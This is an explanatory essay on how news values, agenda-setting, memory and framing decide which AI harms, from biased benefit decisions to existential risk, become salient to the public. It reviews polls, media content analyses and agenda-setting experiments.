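# How news coverage, memory and framing decide which AI risks people notice

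## What it means for an AI risk to be salient

Researchers in communication and the psychology of risk study why some dangers hold public attention while others, sometimes larger, get little. They developed much of their theory on older subjects, such as election campaigns, AIDS and global warming. Artificial intelligence (AI) is newer and more awkward to study because the term covers very different harms. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, misinformation and lost work. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which people can forecast but have never observed.

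People often complain that vivid stories about AI make some of its harms prominent and leave others unnoticed. "Vivid" here means concrete, emotional and easy to picture. A robot that turns on its makers has all of these qualities, unlike a badly weighted formula, which has none.

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) made part of this complaint in an academic paper, *Are the robots taking over?*. They wrote that news outlets had exaggerated how soon human-like AI would arrive, and that a heavy emphasis on risks had distorted public understanding of the technology, though they did not test whether this distortion had occurred. To counter the fear, they cited forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Two of the three authors work for Holistic AI, and the remedies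 they favour include assurance and monitoring of AI systems.

The forecasts are also weaker evidence for the argument than they seem. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. Someone who accepts the experts' 3% forecast could sincerely agree. To show that coverage has distorted beliefs, a researcher would need to know how likely people think extinction is, and what the same people would think if they had read different news.

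### Size, concern, salience and action

People who call an AI risk "prominent" or "neglected" may be referring to its size, how concerned people are about it, its salience, or what governments do about it. Any of these can change without the others changing.

The size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it reaches and how badly it hurts them. Investigators can in principle count cases of present harms, but for existential risk they have only forecasts. The two forecasts that Hilliard and colleagues cite differ by a factor of about eight.

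Concern is the level of worry people report when a survey names a risk. Because the survey brings up the risk, a respondent who has not thought about AI for months can still truthfully say that the idea of losing control of it is worrying.

Salience is how readily an issue or harm comes to mind and how high it ranks against others. Pollsters try to measure it with questions that don't name the risk. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults the standard American version by telephone: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended, and some respondents name more than one problem.

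The two kinds of question can give very different impressions of the same public. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat from AI to human survival, while in the September figures of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, only 1% named the advancement of computers or technology. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so respondents who said AI was taking jobs may have been counted under unemployment, but that category was also at 1%.

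The magazine The Argument found the gap within a single poll, so it doesn't come only from comparing different samples. A quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as an important issue. These voters need not be confused, since a person can think a danger is grave but distant and put grocery prices first.

Open-ended questions have troubles of their own, and three of them bear on AI.

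- People may name what is going badly at the moment, which is not quite the same as what matters to them. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers about the "most important problem" with answers about the "most important issue". The two sets were strikingly similar, and both mostly followed people's view of how serious current problems were. A voter who regards AI as the largest issue of the century, but thinks nothing has broken yet, may never mention it.
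- The wording steers people towards some kinds of danger. Global warming had rarely drawn more than a small number of mentions under the usual question, and Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, got more concern about it from a new version. Gallup's wording points at "this country" and "today". Human extinction is a worldwide danger and a future one, so the standard question plausibly understates how much people would make of it under another wording.
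- Some respondents may simply repeat the headlines. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, distinguished a personal reading of the question (what matters most to me) from a contextual one (what tops the national agenda). In British data from 2005, many of the people who named the campaign's prominent issues were not particularly knowledgeable. If respondents take the contextual reading, news coverage will appear to shape their priorities when they are only reporting what the news is about.

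A low figure for AI in Gallup's table therefore shows only that AI is not among the first things Americans mention when an interviewer asks about the country's problems today. They may still care about it.

Government action means laws, rules, spending and enforcement, and it can lag well behind concern. In the week of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, as CNA reported, Congress had not agreed on any legislation to limit AI, and the main developers had accepted only voluntary safety principles with no stated consequence for breaking them. Salience can also fall while the danger stays the same. Good Authority, a politics site, gives the example of voters who set aside crime or health care because of a hot summer or a sudden flood, even though neither crime nor health care has improved.

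### From event to policy

Researchers describe attention in terms of agendas, which are ranked lists of issues. The media agenda ranks issues by news coverage. The public agenda ranks them by public attention, which pollsters usually estimate from the share of people who name each issue. The policy agenda ranks them by government attention in hearings, bills and official orders. These rankings are relative, so an issue can fall because another one rose.

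Three theories explain most of the differences between the lists. Agenda-setting explains how salience passes from news coverage to the public's list of important issues. The availability heuristic explains why people judge something common or likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Framing explains how the aspects of a problem included in a story affect what people think the problem is and what they want done about it.

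Agenda-setting and framing are easy to confuse because both concern the effects of news. The course text *Agenda Setting Theory* links agenda-setting to how important people think an issue is, and framing to their attitudes about it. This distinction has blurred as scholars who began with the salience of whole issues went on to study the salience of an issue's attributes, which Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe as a move closer to framing. The distinction is still useful for AI, because heavy coverage may persuade people that "AI" is important without settling whether they think of lost jobs, biased software or machines beyond human control.

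Put end to end, the theories describe a chain:

event → news story → memory → judgement → public priority → policy

A reporter learns of an event and writes about it. Some readers remember the story, and what they remember affects how common or dangerous they think such events are. That judgement may make the issue a higher priority for them, and officials who notice the shift may act. Agenda-setting research often compares news coverage directly with public priorities, without examining readers' memory and judgement. The availability heuristic is a proposal about how memory affects judgement. Some studies, such as *AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991), follow a single issue through the whole process over several years.

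The chain is a simplification, and harms can enter it partway along. People can remember images of AI risk that did not come from the news. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who mentioned the film "Terminator", "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said he could "just see" self-driving trucks running day and night along his local interstate. He drew these images from a film and his own trade. He is only one man, but his example is a reminder that researchers cannot attribute every image people have of AI to journalists.

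People can also come to notice AI risks through direct experience. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) makes the common argument that media coverage influences opinion especially on novel technologies with which ordinary people have little personal experience. Many people now use AI systems themselves, which weakens that premise for the technology as a whole, but it may be truer of the harms. Hilliard and colleagues note that people often use AI without knowing it. Presumably, people can also be harmed by a decision without knowing that AI made it.

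Officials, who come last in the sequence, can also start it by holding a hearing or signing ceremony that becomes the day's news. Governments also sometimes act on matters that most of the public never ranked. The sequence is best read as one route to policy that vivid stories might influence.

### Two invented harms and four kinds of invisibility

Two hypothetical harms, with made-up figures, help to distinguish the steps. In the first, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) break into computer networks 20 times in a year. In the second, a scoring system (software that rates people's applications) wrongly refuses benefits to 20,000 people in the same year. All other details of the two harms are left open.

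The second number is a thousand times the first, but that alone doesn't show that the refusals deserve more attention. The first is a count of incidents and the second is a count of people, and neither measures severity. A break-in might expose a few dull files or shut down a hospital, and a refusal might mean a week's delay or the loss of a home. One could also argue that a break-in matters as a warning of what more capable agents might do, in which case its importance lies mostly outside the year's count. So if newspapers ran more stories about the 20 break-ins than about the 20,000 refusals, the coverage would be unbalanced by number of cases, but whether that was a mistake would depend on facts that the counts leave out.

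"Invisible" needs similar care, because a harm can drop out of sight at several points along the chain. The refusals could be invisible in any of these ways:

- Never reported. No outlet covers them. An EBSCO research summary lists, among the powers of the media, that of settling which issues people will not discuss. Silence can have a duller cause, though. If the refusals go out as 20,000 separate letters, there may be no single moment at which a reporter learns that anything has happened.
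- Reported but not remembered. Newspapers run the story, perhaps several times, and a month later few readers can recall it.
- Remembered but ranked low. People can describe the scandal and say it was wrong, but they name inflation or immigration when a pollster asks what matters most. The voters in The Argument's poll who think extinction possible and do not rank AI as important are in this position with respect to existential risk.
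- Ranked high but not acted on. The public puts the refusals near the top of its list, and no agency changes the system.

The complaint about vivid stories applies most naturally to news coverage and memory, where a more dramatic subject might displace a less dramatic one. It applies poorly when the public ranks a harm high and government still does nothing. Any effect the stories had on public priorities is already reflected in that ranking, so the explanation probably lies in lobbying, party conflict or the difficulty of writing a workable rule. Legislative inaction on biased software is therefore weak evidence that killer-robot stories have hidden the problem from the public.

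### What each kind of study can show

Researchers who want to test the claim mostly rely on three designs, and each covers only part of the chain.

In a content analysis, researchers sort news stories into categories by fixed rules, often with more than one person coding the same stories to check agreement. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) applies this method to coverage of AI risks and compares countries and political leanings. Such a study can show how many stories dealt with break-ins or with refused benefits, and how each kind of story described the harm. It cannot show what readers took away or, by itself, whether coverage is out of proportion to the harms. That requires a separate measure of the harms, and for many AI harms no good count exists.

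Researchers can correlate the media's agenda with the public's by comparing a content analysis of the news with a survey. McCombs and Shaw did this for *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters which two or three things the government should concentrate on, then compared the answers with the emphasis each issue received in the news those voters could see. Although their question began "What are you most concerned about these days?", it measured salience in the sense used above because the interviewers did not name the issues.

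The voters' priorities closely matched the news, but the match does not show why. Editors may lead readers, editors may follow what readers already care about, or both may be responding to the same war or rise in prices. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (Iyengar et al., 1982) raised this objection, noting that the Chapel Hill comparison pooled voters from one community at one time. It added that later research had left scholars divided over the direction of cause, and even over whether anyone had demonstrated an effect. Repeated measurements help somewhat, because researchers can see whether coverage rises before salience does, but they still have to rule out an outside event that influenced the newsroom first and the public later.

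A survey experiment can test directly whether what people read changes their answers. Researchers randomly assign people to read different things, then ask everyone the same questions. One group might read about an AI break-in, another about refused benefits, and a third about something unrelated. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the reading, within the limits of sampling error.

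Even so, that version would not test vividness, because break-ins and benefit refusals differ in many ways besides how easy they are to picture. A reader might worry more about the break-in because it seems to have no natural limit. A better design would keep the harm the same and change only how it is described. Half the participants would read that a scoring system wrongly refused benefits to 20,000 people, with the figures and the cause of the error. The other half would read the same facts through the story of one claimant who opens the letter at her kitchen table and loses her flat two months later. If the second group judged such errors more common, or named them more often when asked an open question about the country's problems, the difference would be due to the description. The weakness of this design is that researchers show people the story and question them minutes later. Outside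 the experiment, someone has to decide to print the story, and readers have to notice it among everything else that day and still remember it when a pollster calls.

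## Which AI harms become news

Newsrooms can report only a small part of what happens, so reporters and editors have to choose. Researchers call the qualities that help an event get chosen "news values". Most lists of news values go back to *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), which examined how four Norwegian newspapers presented crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. The paper compares events to radio signals, which are easier to pick up when they are strong and clear, and names twelve factors that make an event more likely to be reported.

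*Delving into the Discourse* (Bednarek and Caple, 2017) gives the full list of twelve news factors. Eight are based on perception and should apply in any culture: frequency, threshold (size), unambiguity, meaningfulness, consonance with what people expect, unexpectedness, continuity and composition. The other four depend on culture and favour elite nations, elite people, individual persons and anything negative.

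Frequency, meaning how long an event takes compared with the gap between editions, is probably the news factor on which AI harms differ most. A murder is over before the next newspaper goes to press, while a social trend can run for years without being news on any one day. A break-in by an AI agent has a date, and usually a moment when the network's owner finds out, but the 20,000 refusal letters have no such moment.

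Individual victims help a story too. The refusals have plenty of victims, but a reporter has to find a claimant who knows that software was responsible and is willing to talk. When reporters find one, a software error can make a strong story. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* gives the example of Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest, which left-leaning American outlets covered. She was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition tool flagged her as a carjacking suspect.

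The 1965 list has no separate entry for conflict, but a quarrel supplies both named people and bad news. After Google fired Timnit Gebru, who had co-led its ethical AI team, reporters could write about the ethics of AI as a dispute between a researcher and a famous company. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that articles mentioning her were among the more critical in the American newspapers they studied.

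A well-known name can make news even when nothing has happened. Galtung (2020) observed that elite people in elite countries get coverage for something as pleasant as a royal birth, while people in poor countries need an earthquake or a coup. Coverage of existential risk depends heavily on famous names because reporters have no incidents to cover. In *Robots vs algorithms*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) treat a 2015 open letter signed by Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky as a milestone in the coverage of AI, and describe it as a warning of existential risks to humanity. The letter gave reporters a document, a date and four famous signatures to report, although the danger had not increased.

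Galtung and Ruge did not claim their list was complete. In *What is news*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001) checked it against stories in three British national dailies and proposed a new set of values, which included celebrity, entertainment, good news and the newspaper's own agenda. A company's announcement of a medical advance clearly fits the newer list.

It is hard to say how well either list predicts the news. Galtung and Ruge expected that an event would be more likely to become news the more factors it satisfied, and that an event strong on one factor would need the others less. These two hypotheses are difficult to refute together, since a story with many factors supports the first and a story with few can support the second. *International News*, a later article in the journal that published the original paper, objected that most tests of the theory neglected data from outside the media.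 Researchers need such data because published stories don't show which events editors turned down.

### From cases to stories

The amount of coverage a harm receives is the product of three quantities:

stories = cases × chance that a case is reported × stories per reported case

The equation is true by definition, so it can't explain anything by itself, but it shows where a gap in coverage comes from. Suppose, again using invented figures, reporters cover 10 of the 20 break-ins and write 30 stories about each of those 10, while they cover five of the 20,000 refusals and write four stories about each of those five.

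| | Break-ins by AI agents | Wrongly refused benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 | 20,000 |
| Chance that a case is reported | 50% | 0.025% |
| Stories per reported case | 30 | 4 |
| Stories | 300 | 20 |

The break-ins get 15 times as many stories as the refusals, although the refusals are 1,000 times as common. The average break-in therefore gets 15,000 times as many stories as the average refusal.

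Most of this difference comes from whether anyone reports the case. A break-in is 2,000 times as likely as a refusal to be reported, but once reported it gets only 7.5 times as many stories. If newspapers gave 30 stories to each of the five refusals they knew about, they would print only 150. If reporters found 75 refusals and gave each the usual four stories, they would match the 300 stories about break-ins. The larger problem in this example is therefore the 19,995 refusals that no reporter heard about, although people who complain about vivid AI stories tend to have in mind the many articles that follow a dramatic case.

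The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a case, however. A reporter who discovered the fault in the scoring system would probably write about one scandal with 20,000 victims, not five separate claimants. Counted that way, the refusals are a single case that is unlikely to come to light but might lead to hundreds of stories if it did. If it led to 600, the refusals would get twice as many stories as the break-ins.

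A long-running harm can get heavy coverage, but someone first has to turn it into an event by suing, leaking a file or spending months on an investigation. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* credits investigative journalists with helping to expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and the problems of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending.

Real records allow only a rough estimate of one term in the equation, the number of articles per reported incident. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos took 2,724 articles about 529 incidents between January 2017 and June 2023 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. That is an average of about five articles per incident, though a few incidents probably had dozens and many had only one or two. The database relies on news reports, so it leaves out incidents that no outlet covered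 and cannot be used to estimate the chance that an incident is reported.

### Who tells reporters about AI

Reporters seldom witness AI harms, so they learn about them from companies, officials, researchers, the people affected or other newsrooms. An outlet can follow up a rival's story with little work, which produces more stories about cases already reported but no coverage of cases that nobody has found.

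Many of these sources work for companies. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample of 208 articles, 155 cited someone who worked for a company, 35 cited a politician or other government source, and eight cited an activist. Of the articles in which everyone cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly presented benefits, compared with 12% of those in which nobody cited had such a stake.

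The sources may not have caused the difference in tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the developer, and a launch is already good news. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves, since 21% of the articles that cited only interested parties still focused mainly on drawbacks.

Interviews give a closer view of how this works. Betts, in *To Know Enough to Ask the Questions*, a master's project at Victoria University of Wellington, spoke to eight New Zealand journalists who had covered high-risk uses of AI. Most of them came to AI through some other beat, and several points in their accounts bear on which harms get reported:

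- Access to records was uneven. Journalists had to file official information requests for government data on AI, and private companies had no duty to disclose anything.
- Academics often supplied the risks. Some journalists relied on them to raise dangers that other sources had left out.
- Distrust did not always lead to checking. One journalist had published a company's claim that its model was 92% accurate and told Betts, "I had no reason not to believe them."
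- Journalists who knew more about AI recognised more risks, and brought into their articles issues that their sources had not mentioned.

Eight interviews cannot show how common these habits are, even in New Zealand, but they suggest why the refused benefits might stay out of the news. The agency and its software supplier hold the records of the errors, and neither has much reason to volunteer them. An organisation that suffers a break-in may also want to hide it, but it tends to know that the break-in happened.

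Governments can also put AI in the news with announcements. French press coverage of AI peaked in 2018, the year President Emmanuel Macron presented a national plan for the technology. Between 2016 and 2019, the names that dominated AI articles in nine French national newspapers were mostly those of technology companies, politicians, carmakers and defence firms. Criticism of particular uses grew when cities began to try them out. Nice's trial of facial recognition at its 2019 carnival, for example, gave opponents of surveillance a specific event to talk about.

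### What researchers found in the coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos did two large content analyses of AI risks in the news. One of them, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used an index of online news to find English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o picked out 12,385 articles that reported at least one negative effect of AI. It then sorted the effects into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier classifications of risk.

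The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned four of these categories. One article can fall into several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
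| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The risks of human-computer interaction, which include relying too much on AI and losing control over one's own decisions, came last, appearing in 9.3% of all the articles. This fits the theory of news values fairly well, because a gradual loss of skill or independence doesn't happen on a particular date and often has no obvious victim.

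The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and conflict in the Middle East may help explain why discrimination was most prominent in South Africa and Israel, but they did not test this. They also left out what Indian, Israeli and South African outlets published in languages other than English.

In the United States, coverage varied with the outlet's politics. Coverage of socioeconomic and environmental risks differed most between right-wing outlets (25.7% of articles) and right-of-centre ones (40.2%). Discrimination and toxic content came up more often in right-wing outlets (36.1%) than in left-wing ones (24.9%), but the two groups often meant different things by these terms. Some right-wing articles, for example, described bias against conservatives.

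None of these categories separates fears of human extinction from other concerns. The category for safety, failures and limitations covered 20.0% of the American articles, but it includes both machines that pursue their own goals and software that works badly, so an article about the end of civilisation could be counted with one about a chatbot's weak guardrails. The benefit refusals would be just as hard to find, since GPT-4o might classify them as discrimination or as system failure depending on how the reporter described them.

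*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* has a separate category for existential risk, which also includes loss of control over AI. The same team used the same news index and the same period, so the two studies overlap and should not count as independent confirmation of each other. This time the sample was 16,312 articles from 27 countries, all reporting negative effects:

| Category | Share of articles |
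|---|---|
| Societal risks, including economic harm and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, including overreliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Existential risk was somewhat more common in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%). It was also somewhat more common in Europe and the Middle East than elsewhere. "Socioeconomic and environmental" was among the largest categories in the six-country results, but articles about jobs and inequality probably account for nearly all of it, given the low figure for the environment here.

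Vicsek and colleagues had three graduate students read and code 208 articles about AI from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Ninety per cent dealt mainly with the present. The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work very well. A quarter mentioned bias or inequality, five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Although the paper came out in 2026, all the articles predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022.

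In the New Zealand study, Betts examined 246 articles from 2025 and found that more of them mentioned benefits than risks, and that their tone was more often positive than negative. The articles often mentioned governance failures and job losses. But journalists described how the harm arises in only 28.7% of their references to a risk, and in 42.6% they named the risk without defining or explaining it.

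### Do doomsday stories dominate?

Existential risk appeared in about one in 14 of the articles in the 27-country study, but that sample included only articles that reported something bad about AI. Of the 42,853 articles the researchers started with, about 1,180, or less than 3%, touched on existential risk.

Other studies have had similar findings. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive evaluations of AI and a focus on economics. A trained classifier found criticism of any kind in only about 7% of 29,342 British and American articles on AI and algorithms from 2015 to 2019. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that societal and economic impacts came up most in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

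News coverage of AI may have become more negative since ChatGPT appeared. Vicsek and colleagues think that later reporting gave more space to catastrophic risks, though their data cannot show this. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a study of established American media, lists existential risk among the main fears it found, alongside disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms and environmental costs. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research on American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023, which found more critical reporting than people had assumed. Critical reporting need not be apocalyptic, since it also includes articles about problems such as biased hiring software.

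Counting articles may understate the prominence of doomsday stories, because a long front-page piece about extinction counts the same as a short item on an inside page about a chatbot's mistake. One alarming headline may also reach more people than 20 reports about regulation. Researchers could address this by weighting each article by its placement or readership. The studies also leave out films.

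Existential risks appeared in almost four times as many articles as environmental risks. People who believe that data centres' demand for power and water deserves more attention could reasonably object to that imbalance. But both categories were small, and economic harm and political manipulation took up far more of the coverage than either.

Of the samples with a stated period, Betts's is the latest, and it ends in 2025. The counts therefore do not show what the balance has been in 2026.

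### Coding errors and the missing count of harms

Machine coding lets researchers study thousands of articles, but it gets some labels wrong. They usually report its accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall, the share of the true cases that the model finds.

GPT-4o scored 0.90 on a human-labelled sample in the six-country study but only 0.60 in the 27-country study. Allaham and colleagues dropped six of their twelve categories because the model missed too many true cases. Recall was at least 0.70 in the categories they kept, but precision in some of these was only in the low to mid 0.60s.

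Errors of this size could distort the figure for existential risk, and a simple correction gives an idea of how much:

true share = measured share × precision ÷ recall

If precision were 0.65 and recall 0.70, the measured 7.2% for existential risk would become 6.7%, because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. It would fall to about 5% if recall were 0.95 instead, and rise to about 9% if precision were 0.90 and recall 0.70. These precision and recall values are illustrative, and the researchers tested the model on summaries of single effects, not on whole articles. Even so, only a far larger error would bring existential risk near the 50.6% for societal risks.

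Missing articles may be a more serious problem. The team could download only 17.5% of the articles it had identified for the six-country study and 26.2% for the other study, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Free websites may well cover AI differently from subscription newspapers. The hand-coded American study partly addresses this problem by covering three major subscription papers, but it includes only 208 articles from a single year.

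Even with better coding, researchers would still lack a separate count of harms to compare the coverage with. The AI Incident Database cannot serve as one because it is itself a collection of news articles, so a close match between the database and the coverage might only reflect their shared source.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* instead compares news coverage with the documents behind the MIT repository. Malicious use ranked third among the seven categories in those documents and second in the news. Misinformation ranked last in the documents but made up a larger share of news coverage. The comparison helps show where journalists and researchers differ, but it only compares one group's attention with another's, and researchers also have fashions and favourite subjects.

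A better count would have to come from records that do not depend on news coverage, such as benefit decisions that a tribunal overturns or security breaches that organisations must report to a regulator. These records are also incomplete. Tribunals hear only from claimants who appeal, and many people with a good case never do. To estimate how many refusals were wrong, an auditor would have to check a random sample of decisions by hand, which requires the agency's permission or a court order.

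## How coverage shapes the public's list of important issues

Researchers can test whether heavy coverage of an issue makes people treat it as more important, even though they have no reliable count of AI harms. Agenda-setting research began with this question. McCombs and Shaw took their hypothesis from Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often failed to tell people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". If he was right, a year of stories about rogue AI agents could make people rank AI higher on their list of problems without changing their opinion of it.

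### The Chapel Hill study

McCombs and Shaw interviewed their 100 uncommitted voters between September 18 and October 6, 1968. They also collected news from the nine sources that supplied nearly all the town's political coverage: four newspapers from Durham and Raleigh, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the NBC and CBS evening news. Coders sorted the news and the voters' answers into the same 15 categories and separated major stories from minor ones by length and position. A television story counted as major if it ran at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories.

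The voters' emphasis on the main issues correlated at 0.967 with the emphasis in major stories and at 0.979 with the emphasis in minor ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But these figures combine all nine sources. For single outlets, the correlation with major stories ranged from 0.30 for *Time* to 0.96. The paper also lists only five main issues, and a very high correlation is more likely to occur by chance with so few.

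McCombs and Shaw checked whether the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate mainly followed news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their favoured candidate or party. People who dislike technology companies might likewise take their priorities on AI from the news as a whole, although they have far more outlets to choose from than voters had in 1968.

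McCombs and Shaw accepted that a correlation could not prove that coverage shaped voters' priorities, but they thought the other explanations less plausible. Most voters had no way to observe a national campaign except through the news, so they and journalists were unlikely to be responding independently to the same events. Other studies had found that journalists and audiences valued different news, and none of the nine sources was based in Chapel Hill, so a near-perfect match would be surprising if editors were following their readers.

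Both replies are weaker when applied to AI. An illustrator whose clients have switched to an image generator knows about lost work from her own experience, without reading about it in a newspaper. Editors can also see which articles people click on now, so they may follow readers' interests more closely than editors did in 1968.

A close match between a town's priorities and its news does not mean that each resident got their own priority from that day's paper. McCombs and Shaw asked voters whether they had come across anything in the past 24 hours about the issue that mattered most to them. Among those with a strong interest in politics, 36% of the people who spoke about their issue with strong feeling had read about it in a newspaper, compared with 58% of those who spoke about it more coolly. These groups had just 25 and 12 members, so the percentages are rough.

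### Comparing two ranked lists

Researchers often compare agendas with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. The table gives invented rankings of five AI harms by news coverage and by public importance.

| Harm | News rank | Public rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by AI agents | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Lost jobs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fake political videos | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
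| Wrongly refused benefits | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Electricity use | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n standing for the number of harms, the formula gives:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8

With only five items, 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because people who put the harms in a random order would reach 0.8 or higher one time in 15. Swapping the two columns would also give 0.8, so the result doesn't show whether the news led the public or followed it.

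Ranks also don't show how many people named each harm. Lost jobs would be first on the public's list of AI harms whether 40% of people named them or 4%, and people could name all five harms far less often than inflation. A high correlation across AI harms could therefore occur even if the public hardly thinks about AI.

Later studies mostly found weaker matches than the Chapel Hill study. McCombs later wrote that the vast majority of comparisons gave correlations of 0.50 or better. He also reported a correlation of 0.78 between news magazine coverage across the 1960s and answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question. A 2019 meta-analysis by Luo and colleagues pooled 67 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.49. In the five-harm example, the correlation would be 0.5 if the public ranked the harms 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, with the most heavily covered harm in third place.

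McCombs took correlations of this size to reflect a substantial degree of influence. They show that the public's list of important issues often matches the list in the news. Pooling many correlations gives a better estimate of how closely the lists agree, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement the news caused.

### Experiments that change the news

Researchers can settle the direction of causation by controlling what people see. In the 1982 television experiments, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the evening news for a week. They edited the recordings so that some viewers saw added stories about weaknesses in American defences, for example, while others saw newscasts without them.

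In one experiment, viewers who saw extra news stories about defence moved it from sixth to second in their ranking of national problems, while a comparison group made no such change. In a second experiment, viewers who saw extra stories about pollution also rated it as more important. Extra stories about inflation made little difference, probably because viewers already rated it so highly. AI ranks lower with the public than inflation did with those viewers, so coverage has plenty of room to raise it.

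These experiments are good evidence that news can change people's priorities, but weaker evidence of how much it does so in ordinary life, because each had only a few dozen participants, who had agreed to watch every broadcast.

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely control the news, so they have tried other methods. King (2018), in lecture slides on his own later experiment, listed some of them, such as comparing towns that received Fox News with towns that did not yet have it, or homes in range of a new television tower with homes where a hill blocked the signal.

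In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) ran an experiment with real news. They recruited 48 mostly small media outlets and had groups of them write and publish articles on approved subjects on randomly assigned dates. Twitter posts about each broad policy area rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 additional posts over the week, and the effect was similar across different groups of people.

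If the extra posts amount to 62.7% of one day's discussion, a normal day has about 21,000 posts and a normal week about 147,000. The articles therefore added roughly 9% to the week's discussion, not 62.7%. That is still a large effect for a few articles, mostly in small outlets.

King and colleagues measured what people said in public, but not what they thought was important. Someone may post about an AI break-in because everyone else is doing so, and tell a pollster the same week that the country's main problem is the price of food. The television experiments measured importance directly but in an artificial setting, so the two designs make up for some of each other's weaknesses.

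### When coverage matters more

The effect of coverage depends partly on how much people can find out for themselves. Weaver and colleagues called the evidence from scores of studies mixed, but thought that on the whole it supported a positive correlation, and often a causal link, between coverage of an issue and how important the public considers it. They thought this was especially so for "unobtrusive" issues, which don't directly touch most people's lives, such as foreign policy or a government scandal. People can see prices rising when they shop, but they rely on reporters to learn about a secret arms deal.

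By this reasoning, news should affect the salience of AI break-ins more than that of lost jobs. Wrongly refused benefits are harder to classify, because the harm is obtrusive but AI's part in it may not be. A claimant feels the refusal at once, but may need news coverage to learn that a scoring system caused it and that thousands of others had the same experience.

People also differ in how much guidance they want from the news. Weaver helped develop the idea of "need for orientation", which combines relevance and uncertainty. The need is low when a subject seems irrelevant to someone, moderate when it seems relevant but they already feel well informed, and highest when it seems relevant and they are unsure about it. The theory predicts that agenda-setting is strongest in that last group. An office worker who expects AI to change her job but doesn't know how would belong to it. A programmer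 who uses AI agents all day may find the subject just as relevant but rely on the news much less.

The University of Kansas' *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018) describes an analysis of 16 countries on five continents. The analysis linked the strength of agenda-setting to people's age, education, political ideology and where they lived, as well as to economic development and media freedom. A result from Chapel Hill may therefore be a poor guide to how AI coverage influences the public elsewhere.

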